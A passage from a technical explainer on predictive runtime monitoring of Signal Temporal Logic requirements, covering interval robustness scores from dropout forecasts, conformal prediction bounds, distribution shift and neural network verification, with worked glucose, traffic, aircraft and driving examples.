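| Predicted value | 96 | 88 | 79 | 73 |
| Range | 94 to 98 | 84 to 92 | 73 to 85 | 65 to 81 |
| Score of x > 70 | [24, 28] | [14, 22] | [3, 15] | [−5, 11] |

G[0,3](x > 70) then scores [−5, 11] at step 0, so the forecast satisfies it weakly but not strongly, even though the single values alone give a score of 3. The shorter requirement G[0,2](x > 70) scores [3, 15] and holds strongly.

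*Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) proves that the interval contains the ordinary score of every signal inside the ranges. It also allows the predicate to be uncertain, such as when a threshold isn't exactly known.

Dong and colleagues state that the lower end of the score is positive exactly when the forecast strongly satisfies the formula, and that the upper end is positive exactly when the forecast weakly satisfies it. These equivalences can fail when an end is zero. If the forecast range is 60 to 70, no value is above 70, so "not x > 70" holds strongly, but its score is [0, 10], and the lower end is not positive. They can also fail for "until", because the score requires the first part to hold at both endpoints, while the definition by Ma and colleagues requires it at neither. The pseudocode from Dong and colleagues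 also starts the minimum for "always" at the current step even when the window begins later, so G[1,3] would wrongly include step 0.

### When two parts of a formula share a value

Ma and colleagues describe strong and weak satisfaction as meaning that all, or some, of the sequences in the flowpipe meet the requirement. Their rules don't always give that result. Take a range from −1 to 1:

| Formula | Interval score | Scores of the actual values | STL-U verdict | What is true |
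|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 ∧ x < 0 | [−1, 1] | −1 to 0 | weakly satisfied | no value satisfies it |
| x > 0 ∨ x ≤ 0 | [−1, 1] | 0 to 1 | not strongly satisfied | every value satisfies it |

In the first row, some values are above 0 and others are below it, so each part holds weakly and the rule for "and" accepts the formula. But x can't be above and below 0 at once. The rules evaluate each part separately over the whole range and then combine the results, which ignores that both parts refer to the same x. The "or" fails for the same reason, since neither part covers the whole range although together they do. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues show that their rules for "x > 0 and x < 0" are consistent with negation, but they don't mention that no value satisfies the formula.

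Realistic requirements can have this problem too. In the earlier example (90 < x < 120) ∨ (80 < x < 110), every value from 85 to 115 satisfies at least one part. Under STL-U, that range still doesn't strongly satisfy the formula, because 85 fails the first part and 115 fails the second. Rewriting the formula as 80 < x < 120 solves this.

If a formula is strongly satisfied under STL-U, every signal within the ranges meets it, and if it is not even weakly satisfied, no signal does. However, a formula can fail strong satisfaction even though every signal meets it, or be weakly satisfied even though none does.

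For many monitoring formulas, the score interval is as narrow as possible. Baird and colleagues prove this for formulas that have no negations and whose margins never fall as the signal rises. The lowest values in the ranges then produce the lowest score, and the highest values produce the highest. The result covers G[0,3](x > 70) and G[0,3]((x < 75) → F[0,2](x > 80)). The second formula qualifies because its implication means "x ≥ 75, or x rises above 80 soon", and both parts become easier to meet as glucose rises. The interval is also as narrow as possible for the low-glucose event F[0,9] G[0,2](x < 70), except that the lowest values produce the highest score and the highest values produce the lowest.

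### From single steps to whole paths

Separate ranges also discard the relationship between steps. Suppose half the dropout runs predict 70 for two neighboring steps and the other half predict 90 for both. No run predicts any change, but two ranges from 70 to 90 allow a jump of 20. The robustness range for a requirement that glucose change by at most 12 between readings would then have a lower end of −8, which comes from a path that no run produced.

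Treating each step separately also affects how often all the real readings stay inside the forecast. If each of ten ranges contains the real value 95% of the time, all ten contain it only about 60% of the time when the errors are independent. Depending on how the errors are related, the share can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. For "always above 70", only readings below the range matter. If misses are equally likely above and below each range, at least 75% of paths never fall below the forecast.

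In *pacSTL*, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on a simulated quadrotor drone. From 1,500 simulated flights, they built a region for the drone's state at each time step, then used another 1,500 to bound how often a new flight would leave it. The bound was between 5.3% and 8.5% for single steps and 9.1% for the whole flight. The whole-flight figure is only slightly higher, presumably because a flight that leaves the region at one step tends to be outside it at the next.

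They then compared two ways to score a requirement on height and speed. Combining the regions with interval rules gave [0.0350, 0.1305]. Scoring whole flights directly gave a narrower interval, [0.0631, 0.1195], and a lower bound on failures of 2.2%. But the regions can be reused without new flights when the requirement changes. Evaluating them took 0.4 seconds, while the direct method took 6.6 seconds, mostly to simulate flights.

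Whole paths are much easier to generate with a dropout network, because each run produces one. A monitor could score all 30 runs with ordinary STL and report the spread of the scores, which would preserve the relationships between steps and between parts of a formula. But the spread would describe how the network's runs vary, not how far its predictions are from real outcomes. Other methods calibrate against real outcomes, including *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025), which puts an interval with guaranteed coverage on the score itself.

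### Combining margin and probability

Alarms and controllers often need one number instead of an interval. An average margin isn't enough because it ignores the forecast's spread. Two forecasts with a mean of 74 mg/dL and standard deviations of 1 and 10 both have an average margin of 4 above 70. *BSTL* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "expected robustness" that accounts for both the degree and the probability of satisfaction. The paper applies it to Bayesian neural networks, which output probability distributions, to monitor computing services that run close to their users. The method also estimates the confidence levels and thresholds at which a requirement holds.

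*Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) uses risk STL for planning. Risk STL handles uncertainty within each predicate by using a risk measure to turn the predicate's probability distribution into one number. The usual rules then combine these numbers. For instance, one could subtract two standard deviations from the mean before computing the margin. The forecasts above would then score 2 and −16.

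### Air quality and traffic

Ma and colleagues tested STL-U on air-quality readings from 437 stations in China and traffic counts from 1,490 street segments in New York. They trained an LSTM on each dataset, then used separate data to choose the type and rate of dropout. They compared several criteria for this choice, including two of their own. Under one, a dropout setting scores higher when its strong and weak verdicts match the verdict on the real sequence. The other uses the confidence levels. Under both, a setting also scores higher when its ranges contain the real sequence.

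The table gives F1 scores for the verdicts on test data. F1 is 1 if every verdict is correct, and each missed violation or false alarm lowers it.

| Criterion for choosing dropout | Air quality | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges contain the real sequence, best setting for each of four types | 0.10 to 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.51 |
| F1 for containing the real sequence | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| A standard loss for uncertain predictions | 0.65 | 0.17 |
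| Strong and weak verdicts | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Confidence levels | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The new criteria have an advantage in this test because they select for roughly what it measures. The table is still a warning for anyone using dropout ranges, because F1 on the air-quality data varied from 0.10 to 0.81 with the same underlying network. Containing the real sequence is a poor criterion by itself, since a very wide range nearly always contains it but seldom strongly satisfies any requirement.

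Ma and colleagues also ran a 30-day simulation of New York in which ten services requested actions such as rerouting traffic. A control center predicted the effects of each request and checked them against 390 requirements. Compared with an ordinary LSTM and STL monitor, their method lowered the air quality index from 57 to 43 (lower is better) and the waiting time of emergency vehicles from 14 to 10 seconds. In a separate test, checking 130,000 flowpipes took only about 281 seconds.

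The number of predicted violations fell from 267 to 189, which Ma and colleagues attribute to more accurate predictions and fewer spurious violations. Checking ranges for strong satisfaction can't explain the drop, because the range includes the mean forecast, so it fails whenever the mean does. The drop could come from better mean forecasts, the use of weak satisfaction, or earlier decisions that left the city with fewer problems. The comparison changes both the forecaster and the monitor, so it can't separate these causes.

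### Glucose warnings

Dong and colleagues tested interval scores on 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. They simulated 85 days per patient in three-minute steps. For each age group, an LSTM used the past 30 minutes to predict the next 30. They ran each LSTM 30 times with dropout and took the 95% range of its predictions. The requirement was that glucose always stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

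They chose the dropout setting with a new two-part loss. One part rewards a high lower end of the score if the real readings meet the requirement, and a low upper end if they don't. The other penalizes the distance by which real readings fall outside the forecast range. The table compares the F1 scores with those of two earlier criteria. The last row is a simple calculation from the share of data with violations (48% for adults, 23% for adolescents and 52% for children), assuming the test data has the same shares.

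| Criterion for choosing dropout | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range contains the real readings | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Strong and weak verdicts | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Interval scores | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| No forecast, always answering "satisfied" | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Interval scores did better than yes-or-no verdicts in every group, which is the clearest evidence in the study that the size of the score helps. For adolescents, however, a monitor that always answered "satisfied" would have a higher F1 score than any of these methods. F1 here treats satisfaction as the result to detect, so correctly predicted violations do not count toward it.

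The loss has a weakness too, because it rewards large scores even if they are inaccurate. Suppose a requirement covers one step, the real reading is 80, and the threshold is 70. With equal weights on both parts, a range from 78 to 82 has a loss of −4. A range from 98 to 102 misses the real reading but has a lower loss, −5. This probably matters less in practice, since the loss is only used to choose among dropout settings.

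Next, Dong and colleagues compared their monitor with ordinary STL applied to the mean of the same dropout forecasts:

| | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning time, mean forecast | 1.2 min | 9.2 min | 10.6 min |
| Average warning time, range | 23.0 min | 23.1 min | 18.7 min |
| F1, mean forecast | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| F1, range | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Warnings came much earlier in all three groups, but F1 fell for adolescents. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because the simulated adolescents' glucose varies more, which makes it harder to predict.

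The earlier warnings come from using a range, not from the graded score. An alarm that sounds when the lower end falls below zero is equivalent to one that sounds when strong satisfaction fails, except when a score is exactly zero or the formula uses "until", so the yes-or-no version of STL-U would have warned just as early. Both monitors also used the dropout settings chosen with the new loss, which favors the monitor that uses the range because the loss evaluates the range's scores.

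A stronger baseline would have been an alarm that sounds when the mean forecast's score drops below a fixed margin, such as 10 mg/dL, since it would also warn earlier than one that waits for zero. If the ranges always had the same width, this alarm and the range-based one could be identical, so a range only helps if it is wider when the forecast is less reliable. Namazi and Shakeri fixed the rate of false alarms, but this comparison doesn't, so an alarm could give a longer warning just by sounding more often.

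### Adjusting insulin and brakes

Dong and colleagues also used the score to adjust basal insulin, the steady background dose from a pump. The rule looks at the lower ends of the scores for "always above 70" and "always below 180":

| Requirement | Lower end of the score | Worst predicted glucose | Basal insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70 | below −20 | below 50 | none |
| Above 70 | −20 to 0 | 50 to 70 | 80% of default |
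| Below 180 | −70 to 0 | 180 to 250 | 120% of default |
| Below 180 | below −70 | above 250 | 150% of default |

The controller checks for low glucose first, so a predicted low takes priority over a predicted high. It can also give the insulin for a meal up to about 45 minutes early, unless current or predicted glucose is low.

In this rule, both the range and the size of the score matter. For the earlier score of [−30, −5], the controller stops basal insulin. If it used only the middle of the forecast range, 52.5 mg/dL, the score would be −17.5 and the controller would reduce the dose to 80%. A yes-or-no verdict would be the same for mild and severe lows.

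Over seven simulated days, the time with glucose between 70 and 180 rose from 90.9% to 96.3% for adults, from 80.9% to 85.2% for adolescents, and from 63.6% to 74.8% for children. All three gains were statistically significant. Dangerous episodes also fell in each group, but significantly only for adults. The baseline was a standard controller with no forecast, so these results combine the effects of forecasting, ranges, graded doses and earlier meal insulin. Comparing the controller with one that uses only the mean forecast and one that uses only yes-or-no verdicts would show how much each contributes.

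A second test simulated cars following another vehicle and required their acceleration to always stay between −6 and 6 m/s². For cautious drivers, the average warning time rose from 0.13 to 1.70 seconds, and the average number of hard brakes and sharp accelerations fell from 4.88 to 0.51. For aggressive drivers, the average number of these events fell from 4.18 to 0.52. But the new controller also limits the brake and throttle to 0.6 even when it predicts no violation, and that limit alone could prevent many of these events.

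## From the forecast's score to a guarantee about the real future

The robustness score shows how much forecast error is possible without changing the verdict. Neural networks have no built-in limit on their errors, so a positive score on a forecast proves nothing about the real signal without a bound on the forecast error. Past data cannot provide a bound that is certain to hold, but conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to calculate one that holds with a chosen probability.

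### Ranking past errors

Suppose we have measured a forecaster's error on each of 99 held-out runs, where a run is one recorded or simulated signal. If a new run comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 known errors, which is the bound, C.

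In general, with K held-out runs (the calibration runs) and a failure probability δ, C is the p-th smallest error, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

If p is larger than K, there is no finite bound. For δ = 5%, the method needs at least 19 calibration runs.

This argument holds for any type of network and any distribution of errors, though a poor forecaster gets a large C. But the runs must be exchangeable, which Cairoli and colleagues define as every ordering of them being equally likely. Overlapping windows from one night usually aren't exchangeable, because neighboring windows share most of their readings. When calibrating offline, Lin, Dutta and colleagues avoid this problem by taking one random window from each run (*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, 2025). The network's training runs are also unsuitable for calibration,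 because its errors on them are usually smaller than on new data.

### Bounding the error in the score

Lindemann and colleagues apply conformal prediction to STL in two ways. In their direct method, the program forecasts the signal in each calibration run from the chosen moment onward, then scores the formula on both the forecast and the actual signal. The error is the predicted score minus the actual score, so a positive error means that the forecast looked safer than reality. C is the p-th smallest of these errors, and the predicted score minus C is a lower bound on the actual score.

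If C is 9 and a new forecast scores 12, the real score is at least 3 with 95% probability. In the running example, the forecast scores 3 for G[0,3](x > 70), so the lower bound is −6. The real score could be on either side of zero, so this bound doesn't show whether the formula will be satisfied or violated. Confirming a violation requires a bound on the opposite error, the real score minus the predicted one. If that bound were 7, the predicted score would have to be below −7 to confirm a violation.

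An alarm based on the lower bound sounds when the predicted score is at or below C. This is the fixed-margin alarm suggested in the previous section, except that past errors now determine the margin. If the formula changes, C must be recomputed, but the forecaster needs no retraining.

Lindemann and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest δ at which a forecast still passes. Their theorem assumes that δ is fixed before the score is seen, so it doesn't guarantee that the δ found by this search is the probability of a violation.

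### Bounding the error at each step

The direct method doesn't show which part of a forecast is the problem. The indirect method bounds the error at each future step and then finds the lowest score that any signal within those bounds could have. This calculation is much like the one for the lower end of the interval score in the previous section, but the ranges come from measured errors instead of dropout.

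All the bounds have to hold at once, and misses at separate steps can add up, as with the separate ranges in the previous section. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the failure probability by the number of predicted steps. G[0,3](x > 70) depends on three predicted values, so each step gets 1.67%, which keeps the total at or below 5%. With 99 calibration runs, p is then 99, so each bound is the largest error seen at that step. Suppose those errors are 4, 8 and 14 mg/dL:

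| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (step 0 is a real reading) | 96 | 88 | 79 | 73 |
| Error bound | 0 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Lowest value in the range | 96 | 84 | 71 | 59 |
| Worst-case margin of x > 70 | 26 | 14 | 1 | −11 |

The worst-case score is −11, lower than the −6 from the direct method, but the table also shows that only step 3 is in doubt. The shorter requirement G[0,2](x > 70) has a worst-case score of 1, so it holds with at least 95% probability. This needs no new calibration because the same ranges work for every formula over these steps. The direct method needs a separate bound for each formula, and two bounds that each hold 95% of the time may both hold only 90% of the time.

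The indirect method also needs more data. At δ = 5%, it needs at least 59 calibration runs for three predicted steps, 239 for 12 steps and 3,999 for 200 steps. The direct method needs 19 in every case.

### Tests on an aircraft and a self-driving car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter jet, which was required to stay at an altitude of at least 750 meters for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. They trained an LSTM on 1,520 runs, calibrated on 5,680 and tested on 100. They also tested the direct method on two neural network controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane through a long left turn. One controller had learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, a mathematical condition meant to keep the car in a safe region. For each controller, they used 700 runs for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing.

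The car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane center, and whenever it was 1.25 or more away, it had to return to less than 1.25 within five seconds and stay there for another five. The table shows the direct method's coverage, which is the number of test runs in which C bounded the error in the score. The target was 95 out of 100.

| System | Requirement | Calibration runs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
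| F-16 | altitude | 5,680 | 96 |
| Car, imitation | stay near center | 200 | 95 |
| Car, barrier function | stay near center | 200 | 95 |
| Car, imitation | return to center | 200 | 98 |
| Car, barrier function | return to center | 200 | 92 |

The 92 is no cause for concern, since a true rate of 95% often gives a result this far off in 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues also checked whether a predicted score above C implied that the real run met the requirement. In every test, this implication held for 98 to 100 of the 100 runs. However, it is automatically true for any run with a predicted score at or below C, so a monitor that never cleared a run would get 100 out of 100. The count therefore doesn't show how many runs the monitor could clear.

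On the F-16, the indirect method passed the same check in all 100 runs, but its scores were more cautious because dividing 5% among 200 steps leaves only 0.025% for each. Even with 5,680 calibration runs, the bound at every step is therefore the largest error at that step. The car's 200 calibration runs were far too few for this method, and collecting more would have taken a long time because the driving simulator runs in real time.

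### Predicting the score without a forecast

Another approach is to train a network to predict the score itself. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, call this quantitative predictive monitoring. Their network takes a system's current state as input and estimates the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of the score over the system's possible futures. For the 5th percentile, the training loss penalizes an estimate that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount.

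The outer two quantiles form an interval, which conformal prediction corrects. For each calibration run, the error is how far the real score falls outside the interval. If the score is inside, the error is minus the distance to the nearer end. For an interval from 2 to 10, a real score of 1 gives an error of 1, and a real score of 5 gives −3. The bound on these errors widens the interval at both ends, or narrows it if the bound is negative. A state counts as safe if the whole interval is above zero, unsafe if it is all below zero, and risky if it contains zero.

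The interval can be narrow for a predictable state and wide for an unpredictable one, whereas the direct method uses the same C for a quiet night and for the hour after a large meal. Predictions also take only microseconds on a graphics processor.

The main drawback is that the network learns one formula, so a new formula generally requires new training. In the tests, training took between 30 minutes and six hours, and generating the data took up to about 20 hours. Cairoli and colleagues simulated 50 possible futures for each of several thousand states. A simulator can produce these, but a real patient's data contain only one future for each state.

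The table gives some of the results for a coverage target of 90%. "Uncertain" means the monitor labeled a safe or unsafe state as risky. The last column compares the average width of the interval with the width of the range that contains the middle 90% of simulated scores.

| System | Correct | Uncertain | Wrong | Coverage | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia, "always" | 83.0% | 14.5% | 2.5% | 88.0% | 2.7 |
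| Anesthesia, "eventually" | 95.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 |
| Heating, room 1 of 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% | 1.1 |
| Gene network, gene 1 of 2 | 89.5% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 89.9% | 1.1 |

These results are good, though slightly weaker than the paper's summary of them. Cairoli and colleagues state that coverage always meets the guarantee, but it fell short for one anesthesia requirement, at 88.0%. They also state that the share of wrong predictions is always below 4%, but it reached 4.5% for one monitor for a pair of genes. Small shortfalls in coverage are expected in a finite test.

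Two trained monitors can be combined with "and" or "or" without retraining. The better method takes the minimum of their quantiles for "and", or the maximum for "or", and then recalibrates the result. For "and", this gave intervals about 10% wider than the ideal range on average, compared with 12.5% for a network trained on the combined formula.

The other way is to take the union of the two calibrated intervals. This can lower the coverage, although Cairoli and colleagues claim that it preserves it. Suppose both intervals run from 0 to 5. In 10% of runs the first score is −1 and the second is 2, in another 10% the scores are swapped, and in the rest both are 2. Each interval covers its own score in 90% of runs, but the score of the "and" is −1 in 20% of runs, so the union covers it in only 80%. In the experiments, the union's coverage stayed above 90%.

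### An average over runs

A 95% guarantee is an average over new runs and over which calibration runs happened to be available, so it does not mean that a particular patient has a 95% chance of being safe tonight. For a fixed set of 99 calibration runs, the true coverage of C typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points in either direction. With 5,680 runs, the typical difference is 0.3 points.

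The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for forecasts that pass, because it limits the share of all runs that the monitor clears and that then violate the requirement, not the share of cleared runs that do. If δ is 5% and the monitor clears only 10% of runs, up to half of those cleared could end in a violation. Lindemann and colleagues note that their probabilities are unconditional. The 5% also applies only to a single check. A monitor that repeats the check every five minutes makes 96 checks in an eight-hour night, and the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher.

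Rare violations are a particular problem. If glucose falls too low on 4% of nights, a bound with 95% coverage could be wrong on every one of them. *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with separate guarantees for runs that meet the requirement and runs that violate it. It also gives more weight to calibration runs that start near the current state. This weighting makes the guarantee more specific to the current state, although it holds for a neighborhood of similar states and not exactly for each one.

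When the future depends on a choice, *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* computes a separate interval for each option. If a car at a crossroads may go straight, turn left or turn right into a one-way street, one interval for all three would run from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. A diffusion model, which generates examples by gradually removing random noise, produces many possible futures from the current state. A classifier sorts these futures by option, and each option has its own calibration. Checking a new formula requires only new scores and a new calibration, which removes the main drawback of quantitative predictive monitoring.

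For the one-way street, using separate intervals cut the total width from 15.4 to 7.4. It made the intervals 18% wider for the requirement to keep a safe distance from another car, because the car met that requirement whichever way it went. In a navigation task, the average width was infinite because two rarely used routes had too few examples. Coverage for individual options was mostly near or above the 90% target but fell as low as 86.2%. The separate intervals show how safe each turn would be, but not which turn the driver will take.

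### When deployment differs from calibration

Calibration runs also have to resemble the runs the monitor will meet in use. Errors on simulated patients may be a poor guide to errors on real ones. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, allow for a difference of limited size. One way to measure it is total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. If this distance is at most ε, their calculation reduces to a small change in the formula for p:

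p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up

With 99 runs and δ = 5%, an ε of 2% means using the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. At 4%, C is the largest error. At 5%, no number of runs gives a finite bound. Limiting the difference between the signals is enough, because the scores computed from them cannot differ by more than the signals do.

Knowing ε is difficult. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of drones and notes that ε is often not exactly known. The paper treats ε as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious. Estimating ε properly requires runs from deployment, and anyone with enough of them could calibrate on them directly.

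Lin and colleagues avoid ε by adjusting the monitor as it runs. Their method, adaptive conformal prediction, changes the working failure probability δₜ after each step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest known error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast δₜ adjusts. With their values, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which tends to raise the bound. Each success raises δₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes undo one miss.

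This guarantees average coverage over a long period without any assumption about the data. With these settings, coverage averages at least 79.5% over 200 steps and at least 89% over 2,100 steps, which is about a week of glucose readings. Misses can still cluster, for example on a single bad night. The theorem also covers the error of the current forecast, whereas the algorithm checks the current bound against the error of a forecast made five steps earlier, because an actual score is known only once its window has passed.

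Raising the bound also causes more false alarms. To limit them, Lin and colleagues save the runs with large errors, group similar ones and train an additional forecaster for each group. The monitor then uses whichever forecaster best fits the recent data.

They tested this on two simulated cars, each controlled by a neural network. One drove through corridors with some of its distance sensors missing, and the other raced among more vehicles than it had in training. The table gives recall (the share of violations the monitor detected) and precision (the share of alarms that were correct).

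| Method | Recall, 5 sensor rays missing | Precision, 5 rays missing | Recall, 5 other vehicles | Precision, 5 other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Conformal | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive, with extra forecasters | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

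The results for the robust method are hard to interpret. Allowing for a shift can only raise C, so with the same forecasts and calibration runs, the robust monitor should catch at least as many violations as the ordinary conformal one. Here it caught fewer, which suggests the two monitors differed in some other way. The shift was also larger than the robust method can handle at δ = 0.1, so its guarantee did not apply.

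When sensors were missing, adjusting the bound left recall unchanged at 0.56. Training new forecasters raised recall to 0.94 and increased the average warning from 3.1 to 4.8 steps, out of a possible five. For the other vehicles, most of the improvement came from the adaptive bound.

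## Requirements that must hold when the forecaster's input is noisy

Calibration on recorded runs already accounts for ordinary sensor noise, because the forecaster's inputs in those runs were noisy too. But the resulting guarantee is an average over many runs, so it doesn't show whether a particular forecast would change much if the last reading had been 2 mg/dL lower. Checking this requires considering every history the sensor could plausibly have recorded.

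### The lowest score within the noise

Let r be the recorded readings and f(r) the network's forecast. If each reading may be wrong by up to ε, the worst-case score of a formula φ is

the minimum of ρ(φ, f(r′)) over all r′ with |r′ᵢ − rᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i

If this minimum is positive, the forecast meets the requirement for every input the noise could produce. The network's noise tolerance for this history is the value of ε up to which the minimum stays positive.

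The score of a single forecast can't replace this calculation, because it limits changes in the predicted values and not in the readings. Take a forecaster that simply extends the line through the last two readings. If the earlier reading is b and the latest is a, it predicts 2a − b and then 3a − 2b. The requirement is G[1,2](x > 70), which covers the two predictions:

| Earlier reading | Latest reading | Step 1 | Step 2 | Score |
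|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 86 | 82 | 78 | 8 |
| 92 | 84 | 76 | 68 | −2 |

The recorded readings, in the first row, give a score of 8. Errors of 2 mg/dL in opposite directions lower the second prediction by 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10, which is more than the score. The noise tolerance is only 1.6 mg/dL, because errors of that size can lower the prediction by 5 × 1.6 = 8.

The worst-case score also depends on which errors can occur together. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) describes two models from earlier work on STL monitoring. In one, each measurement has its own error within fixed limits. The other combines a constant but unknown offset with noise that varies between measurements. A badly calibrated sensor fits the second model better. In the example, an offset shifts both readings equally, so it shifts each prediction by the same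 amount. If the total error of 2 consists of an offset of up to 1.5 and independent noise of up to 0.5, the second prediction falls by at most 1.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 4, and the worst-case score is 4 instead of −2.

When a forecast violates the requirement, the useful score is the highest one over all inputs within the stated noise limits. If that score is negative, sensor error within those limits can't have caused the alarm.

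### Searching for a violating input

The approach that takes the least computation is to search for an input that violates the requirement. A program computes the gradient of the score with respect to each reading, moves the readings a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and returns any reading outside its allowed range to the nearest limit. It repeats this many times, usually from several starting points. In the example, the score is 3a − 2b − 70, so the search lowers a to 84 and raises b to 92.

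Random trials are much less efficient than following the gradient. If both errors are drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, only about one pair in 48 breaks the requirement. With a long input history, the harmful combination can be far rarer, but the gradient still points toward it.

An input that violates the requirement proves that the requirement can fail, because anyone can run the network on it and check. A search that finds no such input doesn't prove that the requirement always holds. Suppose the noise can shift one reading by at most 2. Lowering the reading by 2 reduces the score from 3 to 1, while raising it by 2 first increases the score to 4 and then drops it to −1. A search that starts at the recorded reading and follows the falling score stops at the lower limit, where the score is 1, and misses the violation on the other side. The search is harder because the score depends on a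 single predicted value. Smooth versions of the score, used mainly for training, reduce this problem.

Finding one failure can be much quicker than finding them all. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues compare verification tools on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. On one query, a tool that stops at the first violating input took 1.6 seconds, while one that mapped all violating inputs took almost four hours.

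### Bounding every possible forecast

To prove that no violating input exists, a program has to cover the whole region of inputs at once. Bound propagation does this by computing lower and upper limits on the possible outputs of each layer in turn. A weighted sum is easy to bound, because each input contributes its lowest or highest value depending on the sign of its weight. Nonlinear units are harder to bound, such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise.

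A common solution encloses each nonlinear unit between two straight lines. For example, if a ReLU's input z lies between −2 and 6, its output lies between 0 and 0.75(z + 2). The program then works backward from the network's output, replacing each unit with one of its lines, until the bound is a linear function of the original readings. This function reaches its lowest value when each reading is at one end of its range.

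According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verification program, computing the bounds takes about as long as computing a gradient. The program also handles division, as well as the tanh and multiplication that LSTM forecasters rely on. The bounds are always valid, but they may be loose because the lines that bound each unit leave a gap, and these gaps add up.

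Star sets are an alternative that describes the possible outputs by a center, a few directions, and limits on how far one can move along each. With errors p in the latest reading and q in the earlier one, the forecasts in the example form the set

(82, 78) + p(2, 3) + q(−1, −2), with p and q between −2 and 2

This keeps the two predictions linked, because the same p and q appear in both. A linear layer maps one star set exactly to another. A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative splits the set in two, so an exact calculation may produce a very large number of sets. On the same aircraft query, the exact method used by Tran and colleagues produced 376,352 output sets and took 21 minutes on 16 processor cores. An approximate method can instead keep one somewhat larger set. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) uses star sets to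 bound the predictions of time-series networks for batteries and turbofan engines.

Given a range for each predicted value, the interval rules used for STL-U's scores produce a range for the formula's robustness score. Baird and colleagues turn this range into one of three verdicts. The requirement is true if the whole range is at or above zero, false if it is entirely below zero, and undefined otherwise. Here the ranges come from a calculation that covers every allowed input, so a verdict of "true" proves that the network meets the requirement for all of those inputs, which ranges from dropout runs cannot do.

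### A violation that no input can cause

An undefined verdict may mean that some inputs break the requirement, or only that the ranges lost too much information. Suppose the latest reading has an unknown error d of up to 4 mg/dL, and the network predicts 82 + d at step 1 and 82 − d at step 2, so that a higher reading leads to an earlier predicted peak. The requirement F[1,2](x > 80) means that glucose must exceed 80 at at least one of the two steps.

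| Error d | Step 1 | Step 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 78 | 86 | 6 |
| 0 | 82 | 82 | 2 |
| 4 | 86 | 78 | 6 |
| Separate ranges | 78 to 86 | 78 to 86 | −2 to 6 |

The actual score is 2 + |d|, which is never below 2. The separate ranges allow glucose to be 78 at both steps, which would violate the requirement by 2. No value of d produces that forecast, because any change in d that lowers one prediction raises the other. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Wright and Stark, 2020) calls this loss of information the dependency problem.

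If the range of predicted values at each step is exact, these separate ranges give the exact minimum robustness for "always" over a single inequality such as x > 70. The lowest value across all steps comes from some real input, and that input alone produces the minimum. Separate ranges are therefore enough to prove G[1,2](x > 70). For "eventually", they can give a minimum that is too low, because robustness is low only when the values at every step are low at once, and there may be no single input that causes this.

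Splitting the input region helps. If d is between −4 and 0, step 2 is at least 82, so the score is at least 2. If d is between 0 and 4, the same is true of step 1. Together, these two easy calculations prove that the score is at least 2 over the whole region, which a single calculation could not. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial recommends running many such pieces in parallel, which is practical because each takes little compute. But the number of pieces can become too large. Halving the range of every reading in a 180-step history would give 2¹⁸⁰ pieces, so a verifier has to choose carefully what to split.

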